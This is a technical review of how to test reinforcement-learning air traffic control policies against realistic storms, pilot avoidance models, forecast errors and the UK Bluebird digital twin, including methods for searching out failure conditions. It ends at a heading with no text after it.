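Most generative models produce a two-dimensional map of rain, but *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025) predicts radar echoes at several heights up to three hours ahead. No radar-based source includes the turbulence outside the visible storm cell, because weather radar detects rain and ice rather than rough air.

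### Which weather pilots refuse to enter

An airliner at 39,000 feet can cross heavy rain if the storm's top is at 30,000 feet, but it may turn away from thin cloud with almost no rain. A simulator therefore needs a second model to convert the weather into areas that pilots will not enter. The best documented is the Convective Weather Avoidance Model (CWAM), which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed under NASA sponsorship.

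DeLaura, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Convective Weather Avoidance in Enroute Airspace*, tried more than 100 possible predictors of whether a pilot would deviate. The best was the aircraft's altitude minus the height of the echo top, the highest point from which radar still receives a clear return. Rain intensity added little once the model had the echo tops. The version that Matthews and DeLaura (2010), in *Assessment and Interpretation of En Route Weather Avoidance Fields*, evaluated nevertheless uses both. The laboratory built it as follows:

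1. Find flights above 25,000 feet whose planned path crosses significant rain or high echo tops.
2. Compare the planned path with the path flown. Count a deviation if they differ by more than about 20 kilometres for at least two minutes.
3. For each encounter, record the altitude difference and the share of the surrounding 60 by 60 kilometres that has heavy rain.
4. Sort the encounters into a grid by these two numbers, and calculate the share of pilots in each box who deviated.
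5. Smooth the grid and use it to assign a probability of deviation to every point in the airspace.

Matthews and DeLaura tested the result on 5,235 encounters from twelve days between 2006 and 2008 in three regions of the eastern United States. They predicted a deviation wherever the planned path met a probability of 70% or more.

| | Pilot deviated | Pilot kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a deviation | 998 | 314 |
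| Model predicted no deviation | 566 | 3,357 |

The model correctly predicted 64% of the deviations, and about a quarter of the deviations it predicted did not happen. Overall it was wrong in 17% of encounters, compared with 30% for a rule that always predicts no deviation. The improvement is real but modest, and the conditions favoured the model because it used observed rather than forecast weather, and half the days were ones the laboratory had originally used to fit it.

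Some of the errors come from the labels. In 80 of the 314 false alarms, the pilot manoeuvred around the storm but stayed within 20 kilometres of the planned route. Matthews and DeLaura also report in *Evaluation of Enroute Convective Weather Avoidance Models* that the automatic method for finding deviations originally misclassified about a third of cases, and that an improved version reduced this to just under 10%.

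Other errors matter more for a simulator. Of the missed deviations, 57% involved small isolated cells or pilots who avoided all weather where they had room. Another 21% involved the anvil, the sheet of cloud that spreads downwind from a storm's top. Pilots know anvils are turbulent, but on radar they look like the harmless, decaying cloud behind a storm. A policy tested with CWAM alone could therefore route aircraft through anvils without penalty.

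Pilots also respond differently to the same weather. DeLaura and colleagues describe two flights on the same airway, ten minutes apart and at similar altitudes. One made a wide detour around a cell and the other flew through it. *Innovative Integration of Severe Weather Forecasts into an Extended Arrival Manager* (Temme, Gluchshenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which controllers likewise said that successive aircraft may pass left of a cell, right of it or through severe weather.

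The available routes explain part of this. Matthews and DeLaura found that flights into New York sometimes crossed intense storms when the alternatives were a long detour or airspace full of departures. CWAM's probabilities therefore reflect the traffic rules of its time and place as well as pilots' fear of the weather. If a learned policy opened new routes, pilots might refuse to fly through weather they used to accept.

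*Modeling Probabilistic Safety Margins in Convective Weather Avoidance Within European Airspace* (2025) measures how close aircraft came to radar echoes of 40 dBZ in 16,291 encounters on eight stormy days in 2022. That intensity corresponds very roughly to 12 millimetres of rain an hour. The usual advice is to stay at least 20 nautical miles from a severe storm. Aircraft that deviated had a median margin of 3.7 miles, and the daily medians ranged from 2.3 to 6.9. Pang and colleagues use a fixed margin of 5 miles. If the edge of their ellipse corresponds to 40 dBZ, their simulator would have recorded a storm incursion for more than half of these aircraft. Some of the aircraft with small margins may have flown over the cells.

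The European study also shows how to estimate the margin that pilots want, which nobody observes directly. Let X be the margin on the planned route, S the margin the pilot wants and Y the margin actually flown. A pilot whose route is already clear enough stays on it, and any other pilot moves out to S, so Y = max(X, S). If X and S are independent, then P(Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ y) × P(S ≤ y), so dividing the observed cumulative distribution of Y by that of X gives the cumulative distribution of S.

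A simulator should give each pilot one value of S for the whole encounter. If it instead drew a new decision every 12 seconds, a pilot with a 30% chance of refusing the weather on each draw would have a 97% chance of refusing it at least once in two minutes.

Newer models address some of CWAM's faults. In *Improvements to Convective Weather Avoidance Modeling Using Supervised Learning*, Mattioli, Matthews and colleagues (2020) say that CWAM's shortcomings include its small number of hand-selected cases and its use of only two weather measures. They train a neural network on a larger, automatically labelled set. In *Data-Driven Detection of En-route Convective Weather Avoidance*, Price trained a program on labels from airline pilots and others, used it to label many more flights, and reports better predictions than existing models. In *Translation Products*, the FAA still describes CWAM as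 the basis of its avoidance products, so CWAM remains a reasonable starting point.

### Keeping the future storm hidden from the policy

Suppose two storm cells are 20 miles apart and the gap between them will close in 15 minutes. A policy that receives their true future tracks will always fly around them. In real airspace it would receive a forecast, and some forecasts would wrongly show the gap staying open. A test with perfect forecasts can't show how the policy would respond to those errors. A test with no forecast, like Pang and colleagues' random paths, gives the policy less information than it would have in service, so it may make the policy look worse than it is.

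The simulator should keep two sets of weather data. One contains the storm as it will actually develop, which the simulator uses to move the cells and count incursions. The other contains forecasts, issued every five or ten minutes and already slightly out of date when they arrive, and the policy should receive only these. Simulated pilots should also receive the true current weather ahead of them, because real pilots have onboard radar that gives them a nearly live picture, which they typically use for tactical decisions within 80 miles. The policy will then get some pilot requests that it could not have predicted from its forecasts, as controllers do.

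When a simulation replays a real storm, the most realistic forecasts to use are those that forecasters issued that day. For invented storms, a team can reverse Hentzen and colleagues' first equation. The simulator already has the storm's true centre x(τ), so it draws an error η(τ) and gives the policy the forecast centre x̂(τ) = x(τ) − η(τ). The error should change gradually from one forecast to the next, because an error in a storm's predicted speed usually persists for a while.

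The size of the errors can be based on the critical success index, which most nowcasting studies report. *AlignPre* (2026) defines it as hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms), counted over the points of a map. A perfect forecast scores 1. *FusionCast* (2026) gives scores at several lead times for its own neural network and for optical flow, a standard method that moves the current rain along its recent track. The values below for 15, 30 and 60 minutes are straight-line estimates between the published scores.

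| Minutes ahead | Optical flow | FusionCast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 15 (estimated) | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 30 (estimated) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 60 (estimated) | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

These scores are almost certainly higher than they would be for thunderstorms, because they count any rain above a threshold of 0.1, which is barely drizzle, and the test month was February. With the threshold at 1.0, the score for optical flow at 40 minutes falls from 0.49 to 0.43. For rain of 16 to 64 millimetres an hour, which is closer to what pilots avoid, *CorrectCast* (2026) raises one leading model's score from 0.32 to 0.36, but does not give separate scores for each lead time. Stojnić's statement to the SESAR Joint Undertaking about predictability over 15 to 30 minutes is hard to compare with these results because it did not include a score.

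Forecasts with the same score of 0.36 can also pose different risks to an aircraft. A forecast scores 0.36 if it gets the size of a 10-mile-wide square storm right but places it 4.7 miles off, and an aircraft whose policy leaves a 5-mile margin will just avoid the storm. A forecast also scores 0.36 if it places 36 of 100 equal cells perfectly and misses the other 64, but then the aircraft will fly into storms it had no warning of. A simulator should therefore reproduce position errors, size errors and missed cells separately, not just match the overall score.

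The errors should vary from day to day as well. Matthews and DeLaura tested CWAM with one-hour and two-hour forecasts. On typical days, its predictions of pilot deviations were less accurate with longer forecasts, but on some days the two-hour forecast worked as well as the observed weather. A generator with the same average error every day would leave out both the days when forecasts are accurate and the days when a policy most needs to be cautious.

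### Checking a storm generator against radar archives

A team can check a storm generator before training any policy. The team needs a radar archive covering the airspace and season in which the policy is meant to work, and it should save some days for the check instead of using them to build the generator.

1. **Define a cell once.** The European study uses echoes of at least 40 dBZ with tops of at least 24,500 feet. Run the same cell-finding program on the radar pictures and the simulated ones, because a different definition can change every later number.
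2. **Compare single cells.** Plot the distributions of speed, size and lifetime for real and simulated cells. Look at the extremes as well as the averages, since a few fast or long-lived cells may cause most of the failures.
3. **Compare whole pictures.** Measure the distance between neighbouring cells and the share of airspace they cover. Count how many new cells appear per hour, and how many gaps wide enough for an aircraft close within 15 minutes.
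4. **Use real days as the yardstick.** Real days differ a good deal from one another. A simulated day is plausible if it falls within that range, and a set of simulated days should vary about as much as the real ones.
5. **Compare the forecasts.** At each lead time, check the errors in position and size and the share of cells that the forecast missed.
6. **Compare the detours.** Send the same flights, with the same simple route planner, through simulated and recorded storms. Compare the extra miles, the number of turns and the closest distance to a cell. Then compare the recorded-storm results with the detours that pilots actually flew.

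The most important comparison is between the detours that simulated and real storms cause. A storm generator may get cell shapes slightly wrong and still force realistic detours. It may also match every cell statistic but scatter the cells evenly, so that aircraft can fly between them, when the same cells in a line would block the route for 200 miles.

The storms in Pang and colleagues' study would probably fail several of these checks, beginning with speed. Their cells move at 50 to 90 knots, which is mostly faster than real storms. Ordinary thunderstorms typically move at about 10 to 40 knots, though fast squall lines can exceed 50. The exact comparison depends on the region, but it is easy to make because files like the Spanish nowcasts already list each cell's speed.

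Faster storms can make some maneuvers easier, such as passing behind a cell. Suppose a policy learned this maneuver with cells moving at 70 knots, and the aircraft will reach the cell's path in ten minutes. In that time, a cell moves nearly 12 miles at 70 knots but only 5 at 30 knots. If the policy relies on the training speed, the aircraft will pass almost 7 miles too close to the slower cell, which is more than the whole 5-mile margin. A policy that takes the cell's speed into account may adjust, but it would be working outside the conditions it was trained in.

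The simulated cells are also large. A round cell that the study calls small has a 15-mile radius and covers about 2,400 square kilometres. According to the European study, some analysts use 520 square kilometres as the minimum size for severe storms on a continental scale. A simulated "cell" is therefore closer to a cluster of storms, and the simulator leaves out the small isolated cells that caused most of CWAM's missed deviations.

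Simulated storms also differ from real ones in how long they last. Hentzen and colleagues put the typical life of a thunderstorm cell at around 30 minutes, which is also the maximum length of a simulated run. In real weather, many of the initial cells would disappear in that time and others would form, although large clusters last longer. The simulated cells change shape but last the whole run, and no new ones form, so the policy never has to deal with a storm that appears in front of an aircraft.

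### What seven recorded storm days can show

In *Risk-Adjusted Traffic Management Strategies for Convective Weather Conditions*, Jones and Ellenbogen (2023) tested learning methods for flow management on seven recorded days in the summer of 2019 when storms disrupted traffic in the north-eastern United States. They used each day's flight plans and storm forecasts, and had a program search for the best limits on traffic to five airports and through two regions of airspace.

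The study replays the traffic and the forecasts, but not the actual storms. For each day, the researchers drew 30 possible sequences of airspace capacity from the forecast and simulated the traffic under each. They announce a comparison using the actual weather but report no results from it. Their scores therefore measure how well the plans suit the conditions drawn from the forecast, and any error in a day's forecast carries over into the scores.

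Randomly sampling capacities instead of storms can also lose the spatial pattern of the weather. *Recommending Strategic Air Traffic Management Initiatives in Convective Weather* (Jones, Ellenbogen and Glina, 2021), an earlier study of one storm day, sampled each region's capacity independently. A line of storms that blocks several neighbouring regions at once would then appear only by chance, although that is when traffic managers have the fewest alternatives.

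The 2023 study compared two versions of the search. One looked for the plan with the best average result over all 30 capacity sequences, and the other, more cautious version looked for the plan with the best average over the worst few. On the worst nine sequences, the cautious version handled more flights on five of the seven days, the same number on one and slightly fewer on one. It handled an average of 31 more flights a day, but 17 July alone accounted for 161 of the extra flights, and without that day the average gain falls to about 10.

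The cautious version did better on the worst three sequences on all seven days, by 2.5 to 61 flights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had optimised that version for the same kind of bad outcome they scored, and the other version for something else. Scoring both plans against the storms that actually occurred would have been a fairer test.

Seven days are enough to reveal faults in a method and show that its benefits vary widely, but not to establish how large the benefit is in an average summer. Having 30 sequences per day does not help, because each day's sequences all come from the same forecast. The seven days may not be fully independent either, since 19 and 20 June probably shared a weather pattern. CWAM has the same problem, as only one of its twelve days had mainly small, scattered cells, and on that day the model's predictions were close to chance over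 much of its range.

For a tactical policy, a team can get more out of each recorded day by combining its storms with traffic from other days, or by shifting the storms relative to the routes. This produces new encounters but no new kinds of weather. Suppose a policy always fails on one kind of storm day. Seven randomly chosen storm days without a failure would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that this kind makes up at most about 35% of storm days. Showing that it makes up less than 5% would take 59 days without a failure.

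## Checking simulated aircraft, pilots and traffic against recorded flights

Even with perfectly realistic storms, a test can give misleading results if the simulated aircraft do things that real aircraft can't. In the storm study by Pang and colleagues, aircraft start every turn without delay, change heading instantly and meet no wind, which makes a storm easier to avoid than it would be for an airliner. Researchers can measure many of these differences because control centres such as London's record both radar tracks and controllers' instructions.

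### Differences other than weather

| Difference | Common simplification | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and climb rate | All aircraft of one type climb alike | Real aircraft reach a level earlier or later than the policy expected |
| Wind | No wind, or the policy knows it exactly | Aircraft reach crossing points at the wrong time or drift towards a boundary |
| Turn limits | Headings change instantly | Late turns look safe |
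| Pilot's delay | Pilots respond at once | Late instructions look safe |
| Refusals and requests | Pilots always comply and never ask for anything | The policy never needs a second plan |
| Crowded radio frequency | Any number of instructions can go out at once | Constant small corrections look free |
| Surveillance error | The policy knows every position exactly | A real policy may react to false movements or notice true ones late |
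| Arrivals from neighbouring sectors | Evenly spaced or random | Conflicts at the boundary are too rare or too common |

Most of these simplifications make a policy look better than it is, but unrealistic arrivals can also make it look worse, as they probably did in Pang and colleagues' test of uncertain arrival times.

Suppose the radar picture is 6 seconds old, which is the interval between radar updates in the UK. The controller then waits 15 seconds for a gap on the radio, and the pilot takes another 15 seconds to begin the turn. At 400 knots, the aircraft flies 4 miles in those 36 seconds. The two 15-second delays are illustrative, and a team would have to measure them for its own airspace. Both are probably longer in storms, when more pilots ask to deviate and more refuse a heading that points towards a cell. Each refusal also requires a second exchange on a frequency that is already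 busy.

Wind errors affect some manoeuvres much more than others. If the wind is 20 knots stronger than forecast everywhere, two aircraft on fixed headings drift by the same extra amount, so the error doesn't change the distance between them, although both may drift over a sector boundary. If they are following routes, the pilots correct for the sideways drift, but an aircraft flying into the wind loses 20 knots of ground speed while one flying across it hardly slows down. After ten minutes, the first aircraft is more than 3 miles behind its predicted position. Where the two routes cross, this could remove most of the separation the policy had planned.

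In *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty*, Dias and Rey (2020) calculated how much error of this kind a plan can tolerate. They used mathematical optimisation, not a learned policy, to find the smallest changes of heading and speed that keep a group of aircraft apart for every velocity error within a chosen range. Allowing for errors of 5% either way, or 20 knots at 400 knots, required only slightly larger changes. With larger errors, some groups had no plan that was guaranteed to work. Those aircraft would not necessarily lose separation, because a controller can correct a plan as the errors become visible, but a test without wind still leaves out a real source of difficulty.

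### A turn-rate check on the storm study

Anyone can check a simulator's turns with one formula. In a level turn, tan φ = Vω/g, where φ is the bank angle, V the airspeed, ω the turn rate and g the acceleration due to gravity. Pang and colleagues allow a turn of up to 30 degrees in each 12-second step at 400 knots:

1. The speed of 400 knots is 205.8 metres per second.
2. A turn of 30 degrees in 12 seconds is 2.5 degrees, or 0.0436 radians, per second.
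3. Vω/g is therefore 205.8 × 0.0436 ÷ 9.81 = 0.915, which gives a bank angle of about 42 degrees.

Airliner autopilots normally limit the bank to about 25 or 30 degrees, and often less at cruising altitude. The limit varies with the aircraft and its flight mode, so a team should take it from the manual for each type. At 25 degrees of bank, an aircraft flying at 400 knots turns about 15 degrees in 12 seconds, half what the simulator allows. At 30 degrees of bank, it turns about 19 degrees.

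The 42-degree figure understates how unrealistic the simulated turn is, because it assumes the aircraft turns steadily throughout the step. In the simulator, the aircraft takes up its new heading at the start of the step and then flies straight.

The effect is small for gentle turns and large for emergency ones. Suppose the policy turns the aircraft through 90 degrees to avoid a storm straight ahead. In the simulator this takes three steps, and the aircraft gets 1.8 miles closer to the storm's original position. At 25 degrees of bank the turn takes about 71 seconds and brings the aircraft 5 miles closer, a difference of 3.2 miles. The 36-second delay from the earlier example increases the difference to 7.2 miles, which is more than the study's 5-mile storm margin.

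The published results don't show how often the policy depended on turns like this. Pang and colleagues describe sharp turns in some of the crowded runs, so at least some results are probably too good. Limiting each turn to 15 degrees, retraining the policy and repeating the tests would show how much too good they are. Researchers working with a digital twin of British airspace used more realistic turns in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, where a 10-degree turn takes longer than one 6-second step, so aircraft turn at less than 1.7 degrees per second.

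### How the London digital twin combines recorded and simulated flights

That digital twin, a simulator built from and checked against data from one real airspace, addresses several of the differences in the table. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built by Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin covers the en route airspace of the London Area Control Centre. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every 6 seconds, flight plans and controllers' instructions, and on the agreements under which sectors hand over aircraft.

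The twin can mix replay with simulation. The user chooses one or more of the 32 sectors for a policy to control. Aircraft follow their recorded paths until they enter a chosen sector, and the twin then simulates them until they leave the London airspace. The policy therefore receives aircraft at the times, places and levels at which they really arrived, which is much better than inventing a spacing between them and adding random errors.

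Replayed aircraft can't react to anything the policy does, however. If the policy sends an aircraft into the next sector two minutes earlier than the human controller did, a replayed aircraft there will keep to its recorded path even if the two are about to lose separation. A real controller would turn one of them. A team should therefore examine these losses of separation separately, or simulate the neighbouring sectors too. Pepper and colleagues' twin can simulate those sectors, and people can control them while the policy controls its own.

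The policy can look up a wind forecast but can't see the "true" wind that moves the aircraft. The future storm should be hidden from it in the same way. A simple simulated pilot carries out the policy's instructions. The pilot can respond late, and users can also make it misunderstand an instruction. Pepper and colleagues don't describe pilots who refuse instructions or ask to leave their route.

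Recorded flights could supply realistic pilot delays, but some instructions are logged incorrectly. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the control system often logs "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft start down too early. To correct this, they use radar to measure how long each pilot waited, and relabel the instruction accordingly. This is sensible for checking aircraft motion, but it could also relabel a genuine "descend now" that a pilot was slow to obey. The data would then lose some of the slow responses that a safety test most needs.

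The twin also treats an instruction to "fly at this speed or greater" as an exact speed, and it doesn't yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. Controllers may need them when storms block a route.

The twin runs at about 10 times real time for the whole London airspace, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. Pang and colleagues' policy trained on up to 10,000 hours of simulated flying. One copy of the twin would take about six weeks to simulate that many hours for all of London, or just over eight days for one sector. Training with realistic aircraft is therefore practical, especially if a team runs several copies at once.

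### How the twin varies the aircraft

The twin's aircraft model starts from EUROCONTROL's BADA performance data and equations. Leaving out a temperature correction, BADA calculates the rate of climb or descent as:

rate = (thrust − drag) × true airspeed ÷ (mass × g) × energy share

The energy share is the fraction of spare power that changes the aircraft's height. The rest changes its speed. Mass is in the denominator, so a heavier aircraft climbs more slowly. If a 60-tonne aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, a 70-tonne one with the same thrust, drag and speed climbs at about 1,700. After three minutes it is nearly 900 feet lower, which is almost the full vertical separation minimum. Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's mass, so a policy limited to the same information would lack it too.

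BADA gives one path for each aircraft type and set of conditions. To get a realistic range, the twin's builders replace some of its fixed values with curves that vary from flight to flight. For descents, the drag at height h is:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve for that aircraft type. Each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from the average, such as more drag at high altitudes and less at low ones, and each α is the amount of that pattern in a particular flight. A similar formula gives the airspeed. The builders estimate the patterns and the distribution of the α values from recorded flights. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws a set of α values and puts the resulting curves into BADA's equation. In climbs, it varies thrust instead of drag.

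This keeps the paths physically plausible, because each still obeys BADA's energy equation. It also reproduces local habits, such as the way airlines descend towards London's airports. The model can't yet use an aircraft's recent radar track to detect when the aircraft is unusually heavy or slow, which Pepper and colleagues name as a limit on short-term predictions.

### How closely simulated descents match real ones

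Pepper and colleagues focus their published checks on descending Boeing 737-800s. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the airspace, and descent is the hardest phase to model. They test separately whether the twin produces the right mixture of descents and how well it predicts individual flights.

For the mixture, they compared the durations of simulated descents with those of recorded descents kept out of training, using two measures of the difference between distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which show the share of aircraft that have finished descending by each time. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in duration needed to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of flights, one can calculate it by ranking both sets by duration, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences.

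In an invented example, three real descents take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and three simulated ones take 10.5, 12 and 13.5 minutes. Both averages are 12 minutes, so comparing them would not reveal the difference. But after 10 minutes, a third of the real aircraft have finished descending and none of the simulated ones have. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.33. Pairing the times in order gives differences of 30, 0 and 30 seconds, and their average is the Wasserstein distance, 20 seconds.

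The twin's distribution of times to reach the bottom of the descent differed from the real one by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158 and a Wasserstein distance of 31.8 seconds. The first figure means that the share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points between the simulated and real flights. In 31.8 seconds, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses about 1,060 feet, slightly more than the vertical separation minimum.

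It is hard to judge whether that is good enough, because Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these measures. They argue that BADA can't serve as a benchmark because it produces only one path, but it does allow a rough comparison. A model that gave every aircraft the same descent time would have a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at least 0.5, whatever that time was. The twin's distance is clearly smaller. A stricter test would be to compare it with the distance between two groups of real flights, for example from different months.

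The second check used one week of traffic from July 2019. The researchers started the twin from recorded positions, gave the aircraft their recorded instructions and used the average curves to make one prediction per flight. They then did the same with BADA and calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction errors regardless of direction.

| Descending Boeing 737-800s | Twin | BADA | Reduction in error |
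|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 | 44% |
| Calibrated airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 27% |

Calibrated airspeed is close to what the pilot reads on the instruments. The improvement over BADA is large, but a descent rate wrong by 566 feet per minute would still put an aircraft's predicted level more than 1,100 feet out after two minutes. The comparison may also overstate the twin's accuracy, because the test week falls within the period that supplied the model's training data, July to September 2019. A week from another season or year would be a harder test. The researchers also used wind data reconstructed after the event, which a policy working with live traffic wouldn't have.

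Keane and colleagues report a Wasserstein distance of only 180 to 187 feet per minute for the rate of descent. This doesn't contradict the error of 566, because the twin can produce about the right number of fast and slow descents without correctly predicting which aircraft will descend slowly. A team testing a policy against many possible flights mainly needs the right mixture, but a controller deciding whether one particular aircraft will be level in time needs an accurate prediction for that aircraft.

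Pepper and colleagues also checked the twin's copy of 31 practice exercises from NATS's college for trainee controllers. Trainees had done each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. For each run, the researchers gave the twin the same starting positions and the same instructions at the same moments, then compared its aircraft positions with the simulator's every 6 seconds. Instructors suggested that differences below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

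This is good evidence that the exercises are about as difficult in the twin as at the college, which matters when instructors use them to grade automated controllers. It provides little evidence about real flights, because it compares one simulator with another. An average over all aircraft, times and runs can also hide a large error when two aircraft pass. Keane and colleagues plan to look at the largest error along each path, which would reveal more than an average. They are still assembling the evidence and don't yet claim that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses.

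### Storms are still missing from the twin

The twin can display rainfall and other weather data over live traffic. Pepper and colleagues suggest using this display to estimate delays and the chance that flights will divert. But displaying a storm doesn't make simulated pilots avoid it. Keane and colleagues leave storms that appear during a scenario to future work, and neither group describes a model of how pilots react to storms.

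Replaying a stormy day would not solve the problem. Aircraft would fly their recorded detours outside the chosen sector, but inside it the simulated pilots would follow any heading the policy gave them, even into a storm. The safety measures that Pepper and colleagues list include losses of separation but not storm incursions, so a policy could send every aircraft through the weather and still get a perfect separation score.

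The twin's accuracy figures support tests of ordinary en route control much better than tests in thunderstorms. To use it for storms, a team would need to add moving weather, forecasts with realistic errors, and pilots who ask to deviate and sometimes refuse instructions. Recordings from stormy days would show whether storms also change descent rates, speeds or response times. A model fitted to all flights together might hide these changes by averaging them with data from calmer days.

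Outside researchers can now attempt some of this with *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, which includes environments for training policies on one or several aircraft. Pepper and colleagues planned to leave proprietary and licensed components out of the public release, so the accuracy figures may not apply to it. NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform developed from the project to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

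### Policies that give too many instructions

Controllers try to give few instructions, because each one takes up radio time and adds work for both controller and pilot. Most reinforcement learning policies can act at every time step, and they may do so constantly if the reward doesn't discourage it. This affects safety results as well as workload, because a policy that can correct its mistakes every few seconds doesn't need a plan that stays safe when an instruction arrives late.

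*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* tests a remedy in an artificial sector of the Bluebird twin. In the main scenario, a policy guides two Boeing 757s along routes at the same level for up to 30 minutes. Every 6 seconds it can turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without a penalty for giving instructions, the policy gave an average of 113 per run, often alternating between left and right turns.

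The researchers then added a penalty that is largest at the moment of an instruction and falls to zero over the next minute. Before weighting, one instruction adds 5.5 points. Three instructions a minute apart add 16.5 points, but three in consecutive steps add only 7.5, because each later one restarts the penalty before it has faded much. The policy therefore learns to group its turns into bursts.

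Action-stacking combines each burst of turns into one instruction. When the policy chooses a turn, the program stops the simulated clock, updates the aircraft's assigned heading and queries the policy for another action. It repeats this until the policy does nothing or chooses the other aircraft. Seven right turns of 10 degrees, for example, become "turn right 70 degrees". The method works without changing the training or making the policy choose from a long list of headings.

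The researchers compared it with a policy that had such a list, with 37 actions for the two aircraft instead of five. They ran each policy 100 times.

| Task for two aircraft | Policy | Average instructions per run | Runs with lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow routes | No penalty | 113.0 | Not part of the task |
| Follow routes | Penalty | 14.5 | Not part of the task |
| Follow routes | Penalty and stacking | 7.2 | Not part of the task |
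| Follow routes | 37 actions | 6.3 | Not part of the task |
| Follow routes and avoid each other | Penalty and stacking | 81.2 | 1 |
| Follow routes and avoid each other | 37 actions | 126.3 | 9 |

Action-stacking worked well as long as the policy could ignore the other aircraft. About four instructions per aircraft is close to what a controller might give. Action-stacking also worked in a separate test of single-aircraft climbs, where it merged 15 steps of 1,000 feet into one instruction.

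When the aircraft had to avoid each other, the average rose to 81.2 instructions, or about 41 per aircraft. That exceeds the researchers' target of fewer than 30. At that rate, a controller with ten aircraft would have to give more than 13 instructions a minute, which leaves under 5 seconds for each one and the pilot's reply. The run that the researchers use to illustrate avoidance needed only seven instructions, which is far from typical.

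The reward may explain some of the increase. When the two aircraft are 50 miles apart and on course to pass 5 miles from each other, the safety penalty is about 0.49 points at every step, while the penalty for giving instructions constantly is at most 0.3. The policy can therefore increase its reward by continuing to adjust the headings, although one good early turn would be better.

The stacked policy lost separation in one run, compared with nine for the other policy. The researchers trained only one policy of each kind, so luck in training may account for part of the difference. One loss in 100 encounters between two aircraft, with no storm, is also a very high rate by the standards of real air traffic control.

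To measure how much a policy depends on constant correction, a team can rerun the same scenarios while allowing each aircraft one instruction every 12 seconds, then every minute, then every three minutes. The team can also delay each instruction by a time drawn from recorded flights. If losses of separation rise sharply at one instruction per minute, the policy's original score depended partly on sending instructions more often than any controller could by radio.

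## Searching for the conditions in which the policy fails

A team with realistic simulated storms and aircraft could run its policy through thousands of random encounters and count the failures, but this would measure average performance on the encounters the simulator generates most often. The dangerous encounters may be rare in the simulator and common in real airspace.

Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of ordinary storm encounters, but in half of those where a gap between cells closes just as the aircraft reaches it. If closing gaps make up 1% of the simulated encounters, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. If they make up 10% of encounters in a real summer, the same policy fails in 5.1%, more than eight times as often. Testing on new scenarios from the same generator wouldn't reveal this, because only 1% of them would have closing gaps, so the team has to search for hard cases deliberately.

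### Changing one condition at a time

The simplest way to search is to change one condition and keep everything else, including the trained policy, the same. In *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning*, Badea, Groot and colleagues trained a policy to steer 10 aircraft through randomly shaped, storm-free sectors. It averaged 0.52 losses of separation per run. With 20 aircraft, the same policy averaged 7.22, about 14 times as many. The number of possible pairs of aircraft rises only about fourfold, from 45 to 190, so the extra pairs alone don't explain the increase. The policy's input covers only the two nearest aircraft, which the researchers suspect is too few in dense traffic.

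A policy trained with 20 aircraft averaged 1.48. It could also use a second flight level, so the comparison is not exact, but it mostly resolved conflicts by changing heading and speed. The first policy's problem therefore probably came largely from a lack of training in dense traffic.

Two traffic levels show that performance got worse, but not where it broke down. A team should test several levels and plot the failure rate at each. If failures jump at 13 aircraft, the team can set a clear limit on use, whereas a steady rise would force it to decide how much risk to accept. The same approach works for other conditions:

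| Condition | Values to test | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | From half to twice the training density | Storms, routes and sector |
| Sector shape | Real sectors that the policy has never controlled | Aircraft per square mile |
| Number of storm cells | From none to more than in training | Total area that the cells cover |
| Forecast error | None, then half, equal to and twice the error of real nowcasts | The true storms |

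Keeping the total storm area constant matters when varying the number of cells, because extra cells normally cover more airspace. In Pang and colleagues' random-path tests, three small cells caused about as many incursions as one large cell of similar total area.

Testers can also vary how the other aircraft behave. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) compares ways of training language models to keep drones apart. Training on examples of good decisions reduced near mid-air collisions among the model-controlled drones and between them and drones that followed fixed rules. A method that learns from preferences was less robust in mixed traffic. Pang and colleagues gave every aircraft the same policy, so their tests could not reveal this weakness.

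Changing one condition at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, tested a learned policy that keeps aircraft apart only by changing their speed. In each run, 30 simulated Airbus A320s flew along two crossing routes. When the researchers varied only the minimum permitted speed, the worst setting they found caused 1.60 aircraft per run to come too close to another, compared with 5.40 when they varied the minimum and maximum speeds together.

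The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries a setting where the model predicts many failures or its predictions are very uncertain. Random search found at most 1.00 failures per run with one speed limit and 2.60 with two. A team combining five or six storm conditions would have even more reason to use a guided search.

### Moving the policy to another simulator

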